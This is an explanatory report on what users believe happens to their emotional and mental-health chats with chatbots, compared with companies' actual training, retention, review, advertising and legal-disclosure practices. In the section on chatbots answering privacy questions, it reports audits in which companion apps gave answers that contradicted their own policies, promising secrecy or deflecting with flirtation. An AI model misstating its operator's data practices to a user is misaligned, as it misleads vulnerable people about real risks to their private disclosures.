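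In August and September 2019, Mauriello, Tantivasadakarn and colleagues (2021), in *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)*, recruited 47 staff and students at a university to try seven simple scripted chatbots for a week. Each chatbot taught one way of coping with stress. Doom Bot, for example, asked users to imagine the worst that could happen and plan for it. People mostly described their troubles in a few words, and a quarter of the time in one, such as "Money" or "Family". Nearly everyone who finished the study said they used the chatbots when they were alone.

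The researchers interviewed 13 of them and found them split on privacy. Six found some topics too personal for friends and family but were open to telling a chatbot, and one of them said that chatbots lacked the human habits of judging and "telling secrets". Four knew that their messages were not private and took comfort in therapists' ethical duty of confidentiality. The other three were unsure. One said that, out of loyalty to the brand, they always assumed Apple would keep their things private, although the chatbots ran on the messaging service Telegram.

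They also gave practical reasons for using the chatbots. Five did not want to burden others, such as friends who would be busy during the workday. Three liked being able to decide how much to say, because people tend to press for more. But that advantage depends on the chatbot's script. In Xu and colleagues' diary study, one student felt uncomfortable because the program "kept asking about my problems".

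Mauriello and colleagues then asked the interviewees whom they would rather talk to about each of 13 kinds of stress. The interviewees chose chatbots 79 times out of 169, friends and family 59 times, therapists 29 times and strangers twice. They mostly chose chatbots for everyday decisions and money worries, but often chose people for romantic trouble, family conflict, and sexuality and identity. Many of Elon's respondents in 2026 named these last subjects as things they told only to AI. Better chatbots may explain part of the difference, but Elon published answers only from people who had already said they told AI secrets.

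*Behavior Emotion Therapy System and You* (Osmanovic Thunström, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of BETSY, a Swedish chatbot for mild to moderate anxiety. The researchers began in 2020 by surveying 87 volunteers recruited on social media. Thirty-seven percent said they would talk anonymously to a chatbot about their mental health, 49 percent said maybe and 14 percent said no. Asked what would make them hesitate, several mentioned where the data would go and who would see it.

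One BETSY volunteer explained that with a human you might feel that "this person will keep my secrets", whereas a bot will do "whatever it is programmed to do". This volunteer was thinking of whoever controls the program. The Replika user who saw no risk of "her telling somebody" was thinking of friends and relatives, and trusted the listener because it was a machine. Another BETSY volunteer did not want to discuss their feelings with a computer, because it doesn't have any, but thought a chatbot could be useful for "really embarrassing matters, assuming there wasn't a leak".

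## What do users think happens to their conversations, and are they right?

Of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 17 said they had only a vague idea of what companies did with the things they told a chatbot about their mental health. Participants were aged 18 to 74, and most used ChatGPT. The interviews took place over Zoom in August and September 2024 and lasted about 45 minutes each. The researchers asked people what they used the chatbot for, how they chose it, where they thought their data went, how long it stayed there, what they did to protect it, and who should be responsible for it.

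Participants' guesses varied widely. One man believed that "everything just goes into a big database" and that the system was constantly learning. A woman aged 65 or older thought researchers could see her chats and use them elsewhere. Another participant, who had once helped train AI systems, was sure her conversations ended up in massive data sets with the names removed, and said some companies sold such data. A woman who confided in Snapchat's chatbot thought nobody was really using what she wrote.

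Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders would get hold of their chats. One feared that her issues would "hurt me later", especially when she applied for jobs, and another feared that a lender might turn her down. Several worried less about someone reading their exact words than about what an outsider would conclude from them. Five were mainly afraid of hackers, some because they had heard about data breaches in the news.

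Thirteen participants said they never read privacy policies, and five said they had tried. One woman complained that the policies run to 18 pages and that companies "do it on purpose". Another, who used ChatGPT, couldn't tell whether the "information" that OpenAI uses included what she wrote or only her login details. People who skip the policy may also be reassured that one exists. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys by the communication scholar Joseph Turow in which 75 percent of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies.

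### Why a credit card number can seem more private than a trauma

Some participants guarded their feelings less carefully than their finances. One man said he was a little reassured that he hadn't given ChatGPT any financial information. He had thought about other personal information too, but not enough to put him off. Another man had told a chatbot about his weight and how he saw himself, which he didn't want to burden his wife with. He worried about hacking mainly if it involved a credit card or his children's school.

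People know that a trauma or an anxiety trigger matters a great deal to them, but they struggle to imagine how anybody could exploit it or make money from it. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People protect a card number because its theft leads to an obvious crime. The researchers argue that emotional disclosures can therefore be the information people consider most private but protect least.

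The idea applies to only some of the participants, and Kwesi and colleagues don't say how many. One participant felt the opposite, saying "the deeper I go into my feelings, the less safe it feels", but she carried on because she thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The 13 who feared employers and insurers could also imagine a harm, though not exactly how it would happen.

Guarding a card number more carefully than a diagnosis isn't obviously a mistake, since card fraud is common and chatbot conversations seem to get people into trouble much less often. But a bank can cancel a card and refund the money, while nobody can take back a diagnosis once an employer knows about it. People who protect their card number first may underestimate that more lasting harm.

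The man who talked about his weight also felt safe because, he said, his life was "nothing special" and anyone who got into his data would be disappointed. This is reasonable when it comes to human readers, who have little reason to pick out one ordinary person's chats among those of hundreds of millions. But a company's automated systems can use a dull conversation for training or for choosing an ad just as easily as an interesting one.

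### Health-privacy law

Seven participants assumed that laws such as HIPAA protected their chats. According to HHS, the US health department, HIPAA applies only to three kinds of organization and their "business associates", companies that handle health information on their behalf. The three are health plans; health care providers such as doctors, psychologists and pharmacies, if they handle certain transactions electronically; and clearinghouses, which convert health data from one format to another.

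HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) applies these definitions to apps, case by case. If a woman downloads an app and types in blood pressure readings she took at home, HIPAA does not bind the developer, because she is using the app for her own purposes. This holds if she adds records from her doctor, and even if a doctor recommended the app, because the doctor did not hire the developer. If a clinic contracts with the developer to counsel and monitor its patients through the app, the developer becomes a business associate and HIPAA applies. A developer that makes an app for a health plan and offers a separate version to the public has to follow HIPAA only for the health plan's version.

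HHS wrote these examples years before ChatGPT, but the test still applies because it depends on whom the company works for. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Replika to talk about panic attacks is in the same position as the woman with the blood pressure readings. The seven participants were wrong because they were using general-purpose chatbots they had chosen themselves.

Their reasoning shows why the mistake is easy to make. One man thought that a chatbot with a database of research should also have "all the same procedures and laws". A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked to accept contained something similar. Another participant reasoned that health information is equally sensitive whether a person gives it to a chatbot or a counselor, so the same rules should cover both. HIPAA protects health information according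 to who holds it and usually doesn't cover chatbot companies, though the participant's view is a sensible opinion about what the law should be. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, also found users expecting privacy that the law did not give them.

Chats that HIPAA doesn't cover still have some legal protection. California's consumer privacy law gives residents the right to know what data a company has collected about them, to delete it, and to limit the use of sensitive details such as health and sexual orientation. Nineteen other states have passed consumer privacy laws since 2020, though California's remains the strongest (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*). The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break their own privacy promises.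 None of these protections creates a duty of confidentiality like a therapist's, and users mostly have to exercise their rights themselves.

### Training on conversations

Users who guess that the company learns from their chats are largely right. King and colleagues read 28 privacy policies, help pages and notices from six American developers, most of them as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception because it asked for permission first, but in August 2025 it announced that it would use chats unless people opted out.

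| Company (chatbot) | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Probably | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
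| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |

The evidence that companies train AI on chats is weaker for some than for others. Amazon's written policies don't mention it, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. Google and Meta state only that they could train on chats, and the researchers assumed that companies with such wording do train on them unless they rule it out. The researchers also contradict themselves about whether Google lets users opt out, since their table lists a way to do so but their text says there is no clear way. Because they studied documents, they couldn't check what any company did with its data.

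OpenAI's more recent statements are consistent with those findings. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Opting out affects only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on "temporary" chats, which do not appear in the user's history. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, found that OpenAI's US policy of September 10, 2026, still allowed training unless the user opted out.

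The man who thought the system was constantly learning was right that OpenAI could learn from his chats, but probably wrong about how. ChatGPT can save details about a user for later chats, but the model itself does not change as people type. OpenAI collects conversations and may use them to train future models. It says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in them. Of the six developers, only Microsoft listed the kinds of details it removes, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Someone who has described their job, town and divorce may still be identifiable after their name is removed.

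OpenAI does not train on chats from its business products unless the organization agrees. King and colleagues point out that this creates two classes of user, because organizations with business accounts have privacy by default, while ordinary people have to find the setting to opt out of training.

Companion apps generally offer less choice. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic chatbots: Replika, Nomi, Grok's character Ani, and the Chinese apps Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye. All six companies reserve the right to train or improve their systems with what users write. Grok users can opt out in the settings, Zhumengdao users have to contact the company, and Maoxiang users can do either. Replika, Nomi and Xingye offer no way to opt out.

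Zhan and colleagues argue that even the existing opt-outs mean little, because users also grant the companies broad licenses to their content. Replika's license, for instance, is "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable". But a company that promised not to train on someone's chats and then did so would be breaking its own privacy policy, and a broad license in its terms might not protect it from a regulator. The argument is stronger for Replika and Nomi, whose users grant a broad license and have no opt-out.

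### How long companies keep chats

How long a chat is kept depends on the company and the user's settings. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for three years, separately from the user's account. Every developer that King and colleagues studied appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly to investigate misuse or check quality.

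ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page updated in November 2026, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, and it doesn't delete a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account. It may also keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, which could surprise users who expected that mode to leave no record.

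Deleting a chat doesn't always delete everything connected with it. If someone uploads a letter from their psychiatrist and saves it to ChatGPT's file library, the letter stays there until they delete it separately. Saved memories also have to be deleted separately. And if OpenAI has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting the conversation does not remove its influence on that model.

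Nomi makes the strongest promise of the companion apps, saying that it deletes data immediately and that nobody can recover it. Zhan and colleagues report that Replika gives detailed retention periods for different kinds of data but doesn't say how soon it acts on a request to delete. Most of the six companies also use phrases such as "as long as necessary", which let them decide how long to keep data.

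### Whether staff read them

The participant who thought researchers had access to her chats was closer to the truth than the one who thought nobody was using them. In the policies that King and colleagues studied, Google and OpenAI disclosed that people review some conversations to help train their models. Google asked users to leave out anything they "would not want a reviewer to see". Replika, Nomi and Grok also reserve the right to let authorized staff read chats, in Grok's case to improve the product as well as to investigate misuse.

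Reviewers sometimes learn whose chats they are reading. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing conversations for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from chat data the workers shared with them.

Some 700 million people were using ChatGPT by August 2025, so staff can have read only a tiny share of conversations, and any one chat will probably go unread. But OpenAI monitors content to prevent misuse and harm, so a person is probably more likely to read a conversation about violence or self-harm than one about a difficult boss.

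### Advertising

One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study expected that "whoever is behind ChatGPT" would sell what she said about her mental health, and that someone would use it to influence what she bought. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, but it now shows them to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI says in its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, that it uses personal data to personalize these ads, subject to the user's settings.

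When OpenAI started testing ads, it told users that their past chats and saved memories could influence which ads they saw, but that advertisers would not see the chats. It also said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. Users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI then matches ads only to the current chat. By the company's account, the participant's prediction about targeting has come true, but her prediction that it would sell her words has not.

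Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and now accepted some health and finance ads. This does not by itself break the earlier promise, because OpenAI can accept an ad for a health product without showing it beside a conversation about depression. But users have to keep checking the rules to know whether the promise still holds.

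Advertisers can also aim ChatGPT ads at people whose email addresses or phone numbers they already have. They upload a list, and OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users. Cox's *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026) reported this for the news site 404 Media, which had bought ads to see how the system worked, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) summarizes the results. Advertisers can choose conversation topics too. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that the advertiser can't see who matched. But if an advertiser picks a topic and someone clicks on the ad, the advertiser can guess what that person was talking about.

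Users in the European Union have more say over whether OpenAI uses their past chats for ads. Its EU policy requires their consent, according to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026). Without consent, OpenAI chooses ads based on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device.

The evidence for companion apps is older. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gave privacy warnings to all 11 romantic chatbots it reviewed that February. *Romantic AI*, Mozilla's review of the app of that name, reported 24,354 ad trackers in one minute of use. That figure presumably includes repeated contacts with the same companies, and trackers usually collect information about the device and the user's activity, not the text of conversations. Still, some people would prefer advertisers not to know that they use a romantic chatbot.

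### Police and courts

US courts generally let a therapist refuse to reveal what a patient said in treatment, but OpenAI doesn't promise its users similar confidentiality. Its US privacy policy allows it to give personal data to government authorities and others when the law requires it. It may also do so without a legal demand, for example to protect someone's safety, or if it decides in its "sole discretion" that a user has broken its rules or the law.

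Courts can also make a company keep chats that users have deleted. In 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI told users that it normally erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons, and that the order did not affect their choice about whether it could train on their chats. The chats mattered only as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and the order to preserve them did not require OpenAI to hand them over. But while the order was in force, people who deleted a conversation about an affair or an addiction could not be sure it was gone.

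Kwesi and colleagues report fears mainly about employers, insurers and hackers, and hardly any about courts. This fits with DuckDuckGo's survey, in which only a quarter of respondents knew that courts or police can subpoena chats. Users seem to worry too little about this risk, because the companies openly say they will hand over data when the law requires it.

### When the chatbot answers the question itself

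Asking a chatbot about privacy is easier than reading a policy, but chatbots on romantic apps often give wrong answers. *"Trust Me Over My Privacy Policy"*, by Ragab, Mannan and Youssef, audited AI girlfriend apps in 2024. *Let's Get Back to Flirting*, by Mishevska, Cebe and Rehayee, repeated the audit on 15 AI boyfriend apps. The second study asked each chatbot 16 standard questions, on subjects such as location tracking, deletion and sharing with third parties, and compared its first reply with the app's official policy.

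On average, 11 of the 16 replies contradicted the policy, and every app gave some inconsistent answers. The rate was higher than among the 19 girlfriend apps, especially on data collection and security. Some chatbots answered with declarations of love such as "It's just you and me", even when the company disclosed data sharing in its policy. Others promised to keep the user's secrets or changed the subject to flirting.

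A chatbot playing a boyfriend produces what a boyfriend might say, and it can't reliably describe the company's practices unless the developer has given it the policy. Mishevska and colleagues recorded only one reply to each question in their audit, and a chatbot might answer differently the next time. They also compared the replies with policies, so their results can't show whether the companies follow those policies. The typical policy required about a twelfth-grade reading level, which makes it more tempting to trust the chatbot's answer.

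### Replika and the Italian regulator

In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024) tried to test what a companion company does in practice, first by comparing Replika's policies with reports by journalists and regulators. Luka, the company behind Replika, collected users' messages, photos and voice recordings, including anything they revealed about their health, religion or sexual orientation. It said it did not use these details for marketing. It did share other data with advertising companies, and the opt-outs appeared to cover its website but not the app.

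On March 28, one of the researchers asked Luka for a copy of the data it held about him, as its policy allowed. He had received nothing by August 10. European law normally gives companies a month to answer, or three in complicated cases. His case is direct evidence that Luka failed to follow its policy, though one unanswered request can't show how it treats everyone.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Luka, the company that makes Replika, from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros for lacking a proper legal basis for processing the data, having an inadequate privacy policy, and not checking users' ages. These findings concerned Replika as it was in early 2023, so they don't show how the company handles data now.

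### Which fears have come true

The participants who worried about employers had reason to if they used a work account. OpenAI's US policy allows the administrators of a business account to read what its users write. If someone signs up with a work email address, OpenAI may also tell the employer that the account exists. There is less evidence to support the fear for personal accounts. Documented cases of a chatbot company passing someone's private chats to an employer or an insurer are hard to find, and OpenAI does not name insurers among the recipients in its policy.

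Some chats have become public without any hacking. ChatGPT users could share a conversation through a link, and OpenAI made some of these pages available to search engines, so a user who sent a chat to one friend could have exposed it to anyone who searched for the right words. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posts shared Nova chats where search engines can find them, with the user's name removed. Users who never shared a chat were not affected.

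Users may also lose control of their chats when a company changes owners. OpenAI says it may transfer personal data to a new owner in a sale or bankruptcy, and may disclose it to prospective buyers beforehand. Nomi's terms allow it to use what people write in the financing or sale of the service, which Zhan and colleagues say treats intimate chat histories as corporate assets.

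## Why do people who worry about privacy keep disclosing, and how do they protect themselves?

In Kwesi and colleagues' study, 13 of the 21 participants feared that outsiders such as employers or insurers would get hold of their chats, but none of the 21 said they wanted to stop using their chatbot. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this mismatch between how much people say they value privacy and what they do about it. Participants often advised others to read privacy policies and check their settings, but rarely did so themselves.

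Larger studies find that people consider chatbot conversations sensitive and still reveal a good deal about themselves. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of about 300 respondents considered these conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a classifier found personal health information in 21 percent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Much of it was mild, such as an age or occupation that someone gave to get better fitness advice. About 8 percent of the health disclosures, or under 2 percent of all the conversations, concerned a stigmatized matter such as mental illness, drug use or a sexually transmitted infection.

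Different people answered the survey and wrote the chats, so these figures can't show that the same person both worries and discloses. Studies of users also miss people whose worries keep them away from chatbots. In Pew's survey, more than half of the adults who never use chatbots gave privacy as a major reason. Some of the paradox therefore comes from whom researchers choose to study. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Kwesi and colleagues cite, warns more broadly that the term oversimplifies behavior that depends heavily on context and can hide people's specific reasons for it. Chatbot users mainly give four reasons: they need relief now, they think their data is lost anyway, they trust the company, or they have nobody else to tell.

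### Relief now, harm later

Eleven participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study took no precautions. Seven of the eleven saw that disclosure might harm them but put immediate emotional relief first. One said that instead of thinking about what AI might do in the future, she had been thinking, "How can I help myself right now?"

Kwesi and colleagues connect this continued disclosure to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to weigh an immediate reward far more heavily than a later harm. They argue that distress strengthens this tendency because anxious or depressed people have less energy to look for information and weigh risks. They call the result an "emergency privacy trade-off". One participant observed that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN", a service that hides a user's location and network address from the websites they visit.

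However, putting relief first isn't necessarily a mistake, because the relief is immediate and fairly certain, while the harm is distant and may never come. To establish that people discount the future too steeply, researchers would have to show that they later regret their choice, and these interviews took place only once. The better reason to doubt the participants' judgment is that most had only a vague idea of the risk.

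The benefit also depends on disclosing details. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot was empathetic. Most did not believe it could share their feelings or care about them as a person would. They still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because its replies showed an in-depth understanding of their situation and were useful. Reminding users like these that they are talking to a machine would do little to restrain them, because they already know it.

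### Resignation and the wish to help

Five of the eleven expressed privacy resignation, the belief that protecting one's data is pointless because it will be taken whatever one does. One said, "I can't stop it anyway". A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues reasoned that if companies were going to use her data regardless, she might as well benefit from it too.

Users can't control most of what happens to a chat once they send it, but most of the large general assistants let them opt out of having their chats used for training. Resigned users are therefore wrong to conclude that nothing they do matters. Still, the opt-out helps only those who believe the company will honor it. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study had opted out and still wasn't sure that OpenAI was being honest about it.

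Another five of the eleven hoped their conversations would improve AI and so help other people. Their disclosure is not paradoxical, because they want the company to use what they write.

The three counts add up to 17 for eleven people, so several participants must have given more than one reason. For example, the Replika user who felt less safe the more she shared thought the benefits outweighed the risks. She also hoped her data would improve the AI even slightly, in which case "maybe I've done my part". Because the reasons overlap, the counts can't show which matters most.

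### Trust in the company

Others who took no precautions trusted the company. One believed that his mental health data "could only be used for good". Kwesi and colleagues don't say how many felt this way, but they asked who should be responsible for protecting the data. Eleven of the 21 named the companies, six named users themselves, and four named the government. Those who held users responsible disguised their details more often. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, but people who take no precautions may also find it comforting to say that protecting the data is someone else's job.

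Companion-app users described similar trust. One told Chiu and Foote that the company would use the data "wisely and prudently". Another had studied the company's privacy rules before confiding anything. Several at first felt more at ease with small companies, such as the one behind Replika, than with technology giants, but they became less trusting when they considered whether a small company could afford good security.

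*A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely privacy concern and trust go with Chinese students' intention to use AI mental health services. The researchers collected answers from 375 students between April 20 and 23, 2026, through their own contacts and groups on the messaging app WeChat. Students rated statements from one to five, and their average score was higher for privacy concern (3.69) than for trust or intention to use the services (both 3.38).

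Fan and colleagues then fitted a model in which privacy concern could be linked to intention directly or through trust. Students whose privacy concern was one standard deviation higher had trust scores 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Their intention scores were 0.22 standard deviations lower, 0.09 through the direct link and 0.13 through trust. The link between trust and intention was much stronger, at 0.60.

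Worry alone only weakly predicts who intends to use these services. Its simple correlation with intention was −0.22, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in intention. Worried students also found AI about as useful and empathetic as unworried ones did, which fits the idea that people see both the benefit and the risk.

The survey is weaker evidence about trust in companies because its trust questions were about whether AI was credible and its suggestions accurate and reliable, not whether a company would keep a secret. Fan and colleagues also asked about AI services in general and did not ask whether students had ever used one, so the answers mostly concern a hypothetical service. Because students answered everything at one sitting, the model can't show whether trust makes students willing to use AI or whether willing students report more trust.

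### Nobody else to tell

Vecchione and colleagues argue that many people who worry about privacy keep confiding in chatbots because they lack a good alternative. They studied 18 American adults who already used a general-purpose chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health, recruited through flyers, a TikTok video, and professional and community networks. Over six months, the researchers interviewed all 18, asked eight to keep a diary of their chats for four weeks, held two focus groups with seven people in total, and interviewed eight a second time.

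Most participants had not set out to confide in a chatbot. They began by using it for work, school assignments or planning, and then started asking about relationships, venting and looking for ways to cope. The researchers call this "relational drift". One participant could not remember how it had started and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Because people who drift into confiding never make a single decision to do so, they have no obvious moment to consider privacy.

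ChatGPT histories fit this account. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 users in the United States and Europe to request their full histories from OpenAI and donate them. The 138,000 conversations ran from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and they disclosed more kinds of personal data, more often. Conversations about health and mental health also became more common. ChatGPT improved over the same period, which may have contributed as much as familiarity did. People willing to donate their conversations for five dollars are also probably less guarded than most users.

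Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants could not afford other help. One had stopped therapy because of the expense. Another could not pay $200, or the lower rate that the online therapy company BetterHelp then offered. Others had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs, or faced waiting lists of several months. Even people who could see a therapist or talk to friends used the chatbot to fill gaps, for example late at night or when they felt they had complained to their friends enough. One wished for a person to talk to.

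People who hide their identity from their family have more reason than most to confide in a chatbot, and more to lose if the conversation leaks. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some who had not come out valued a chatbot because it kept them from being judged by the people around them. Others feared that the chatbot itself would expose them, and one imagined it "hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people".

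Vecchione and colleagues also found that people who knew more about companies' data practices did not reliably worry more or protect themselves more. They conclude that users lack options, not information, and that laws requiring companies to disclose risks will therefore change little. But the study had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between knowledge and caution. It also recruited only people who still used a chatbot every week, which excluded anyone who had learned about the risks and quit.

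The researchers say they began with the view that existing AI governance is inadequate for the way people use these systems for emotional support, and they ask readers to take this into account. Their prior view matters more for the argument that companies' commercial incentives are to blame than for participants' own accounts of cost and loneliness.

An observational study suggests that inattention also plays a part. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarizing text and drafting emails. The researchers had planted names, addresses and other personal details in the material. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain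 kinds of personal details, with options to remove, fake or generalize them. The students then protected more information, sometimes by editing the text themselves.

Every student had the panel in the second session, so part of the change may have come from practice or from guessing the study's purpose. The tasks were also office work with invented details, and people in distress may ignore a warning that they would heed at work. Still, the students were able to be more careful without any new alternative to the chatbot, which suggests that Vecchione and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover everyone.

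### What people do to protect themselves

The other ten participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study did take precautions, and most disguised what they wrote. One left out real names and exact dates, explaining that you can speak freely as long as you are careful how you say things. Another kept her messages anonymous so that the chatbot could not build a "dossier" on her. A third asked the chatbot to tell a story about "a 65-year-old woman in a book", and then discussed her own troubles as the character's. She was between 65 and 74 herself, so the character still indicated her approximate age.

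Four participants in the study used technical measures. One muted her laptop's camera and microphone, one opted out of training, and one used an ad blocker and a VPN, though he doubted they protected him completely.

Chiu and Foote's companion-app users protected themselves in similar ways. Four used fake names, one used a separate email address, four withheld photos and two withheld government identifiers such as Social Security numbers. One thought ordinary text was safe because nobody could trace it to her, but that a company could trace a photo of her face. She was only partly right, because the company can usually link text to the account that sent it. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants used temporary chats or a service that did not require an account. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because they preferred Anthropic's privacy promises at the time.

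Some users in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) protected their acquaintances' privacy too, by giving them fictional names. Some also deleted AI characters that held sensitive conversations, used VPNs, or ran software on their own computers. Some wanted reassurance that companies honor deletion requests.

These methods protect against different things, and most leave the company with the text of the conversation.

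| Method | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake names, vague dates, no photos | A stranger recognizing the user, or people they mention, from the text | The account's email address or phone number, and anything the story implies |
| Presenting one's troubles as fiction | Readers taking the text as a direct statement about the user | Details that match the user's life |
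| A separate email address, or no account | An easy link from the chats to the user's name | Information about the device and network, and the text itself |
| Temporary chats | Someone finding the chat in the user's history; training, in ChatGPT's case | A copy that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days |
| Opting out of training | Use of new chats to train future models | Storage, staff review and court orders |
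| Choosing a stricter company | Uses of data that the company's policy rules out | Later changes to the policy |
| VPN, ad blocker, muted microphone | Some tracking of location and browsing; unwanted recording | Everything the user types |
| Deleting chats | Someone finding them on the phone; long-term storage in most cases | Copies kept for legal or security reasons, and models already trained on them |
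| Running a model on one's own computer | The chatbot company seeing the conversation at all | Anyone who can use the computer |

The table also shows that people can protect themselves from the wrong threat. A fake name doesn't help someone whose husband picks up the phone and recognizes the marriage in the chat. A temporary chat is more useful there. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears could log in and read the questions. Kwesi and colleagues also found a mismatch between threats and protections. People who feared hackers often withheld identifying details, but people who feared employers or insurers seldom did anything, even though leaving out their names would have helped them too.

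Choosing a company for its privacy promises protects people only until the company changes its policy. When Anthropic switched to training on chats by default in 2025, people who had chosen Claude for its privacy had to notice the new default and change a setting to keep the same protection.

Precautions can also lead people to say more. The ten participants who took them said they were far more comfortable making emotional disclosures than they would have been otherwise. Kwesi and colleagues relate this to earlier experiments by Brandimarte and colleagues, in which people disclosed more when they felt in control. If the precautions work, people can get help without giving up much privacy. If they don't, people may end up more exposed than if they had taken none and stayed wary.

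### What a disguised conversation still reveals

Language models can infer things that a user never stated, which makes a story harder to disguise. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can prevent this. They gave 240 American adults four short comments each. From each comment, a model could infer one fact about the writer, such as their occupation or where they lived. The researchers told participants the fact, asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, and then had a model try to infer it from the new version.

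Only 28 percent of participants' rewrites succeeded, compared with half of ChatGPT's under the same instructions. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich, and showed that the writer lived in the city. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model could still identify the city because few palaces have such a story. One participant did better by also changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a "local ghost story spot".

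The researchers examined 124 of the rewrites closely. Participants most often paraphrased the text, which worked in 37 percent of cases. Using more general terms worked in 67 percent and making the statement ambiguous in 71 percent. These rates are too high to apply to users in general, because the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures. The ranking is more useful, and it suggests that being vague about dates and places, as one of Kwesi and colleagues' participants was, hides more than rewording does. Participants were also working with other people's comments and knew exactly what to hide, whereas someone writing about their own divorce usually doesn't know which detail will identify them.

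Wang, Keedy and colleagues estimated how much personal information a whole conversation reveals in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026). To avoid collecting real people's private information, they simulated the users. They took 240 profiles from a national health survey and had one AI model play each person in a chat about their troubles while another played the chatbot. They told the first model to treat personal information as private and to stay vague about sensitive subjects, much as a careful user would. The model that had played the chatbot then read each transcript, without seeing the profile, and guessed 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and mental health conditions, with up to three guesses for each.

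On average, the model's first guess was right for 33 percent of the 21 facts, and at least one of its three guesses was right for 41 percent. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and in 45 percent it guessed all six. These six-fact results look more impressive than they are because they count any of the three guesses. One of the facts, the person's level of distress, had only three possible values, so three guesses were almost certain to include the right one. Short conversations and those of less distressed people revealed nearly as much as the others.

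The researchers compared the simulation with transcripts of real counseling sessions. Simulated users and real clients both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but not the same ones. Simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86 percent of conversations, compared with 27 percent of real sessions. Age came up in 47 percent of simulated conversations and 88 percent of real sessions. The study probably overstates how much real users reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. Real counseling clients may also differ from chatbot users, since a therapist asks them questions and owes them confidentiality.

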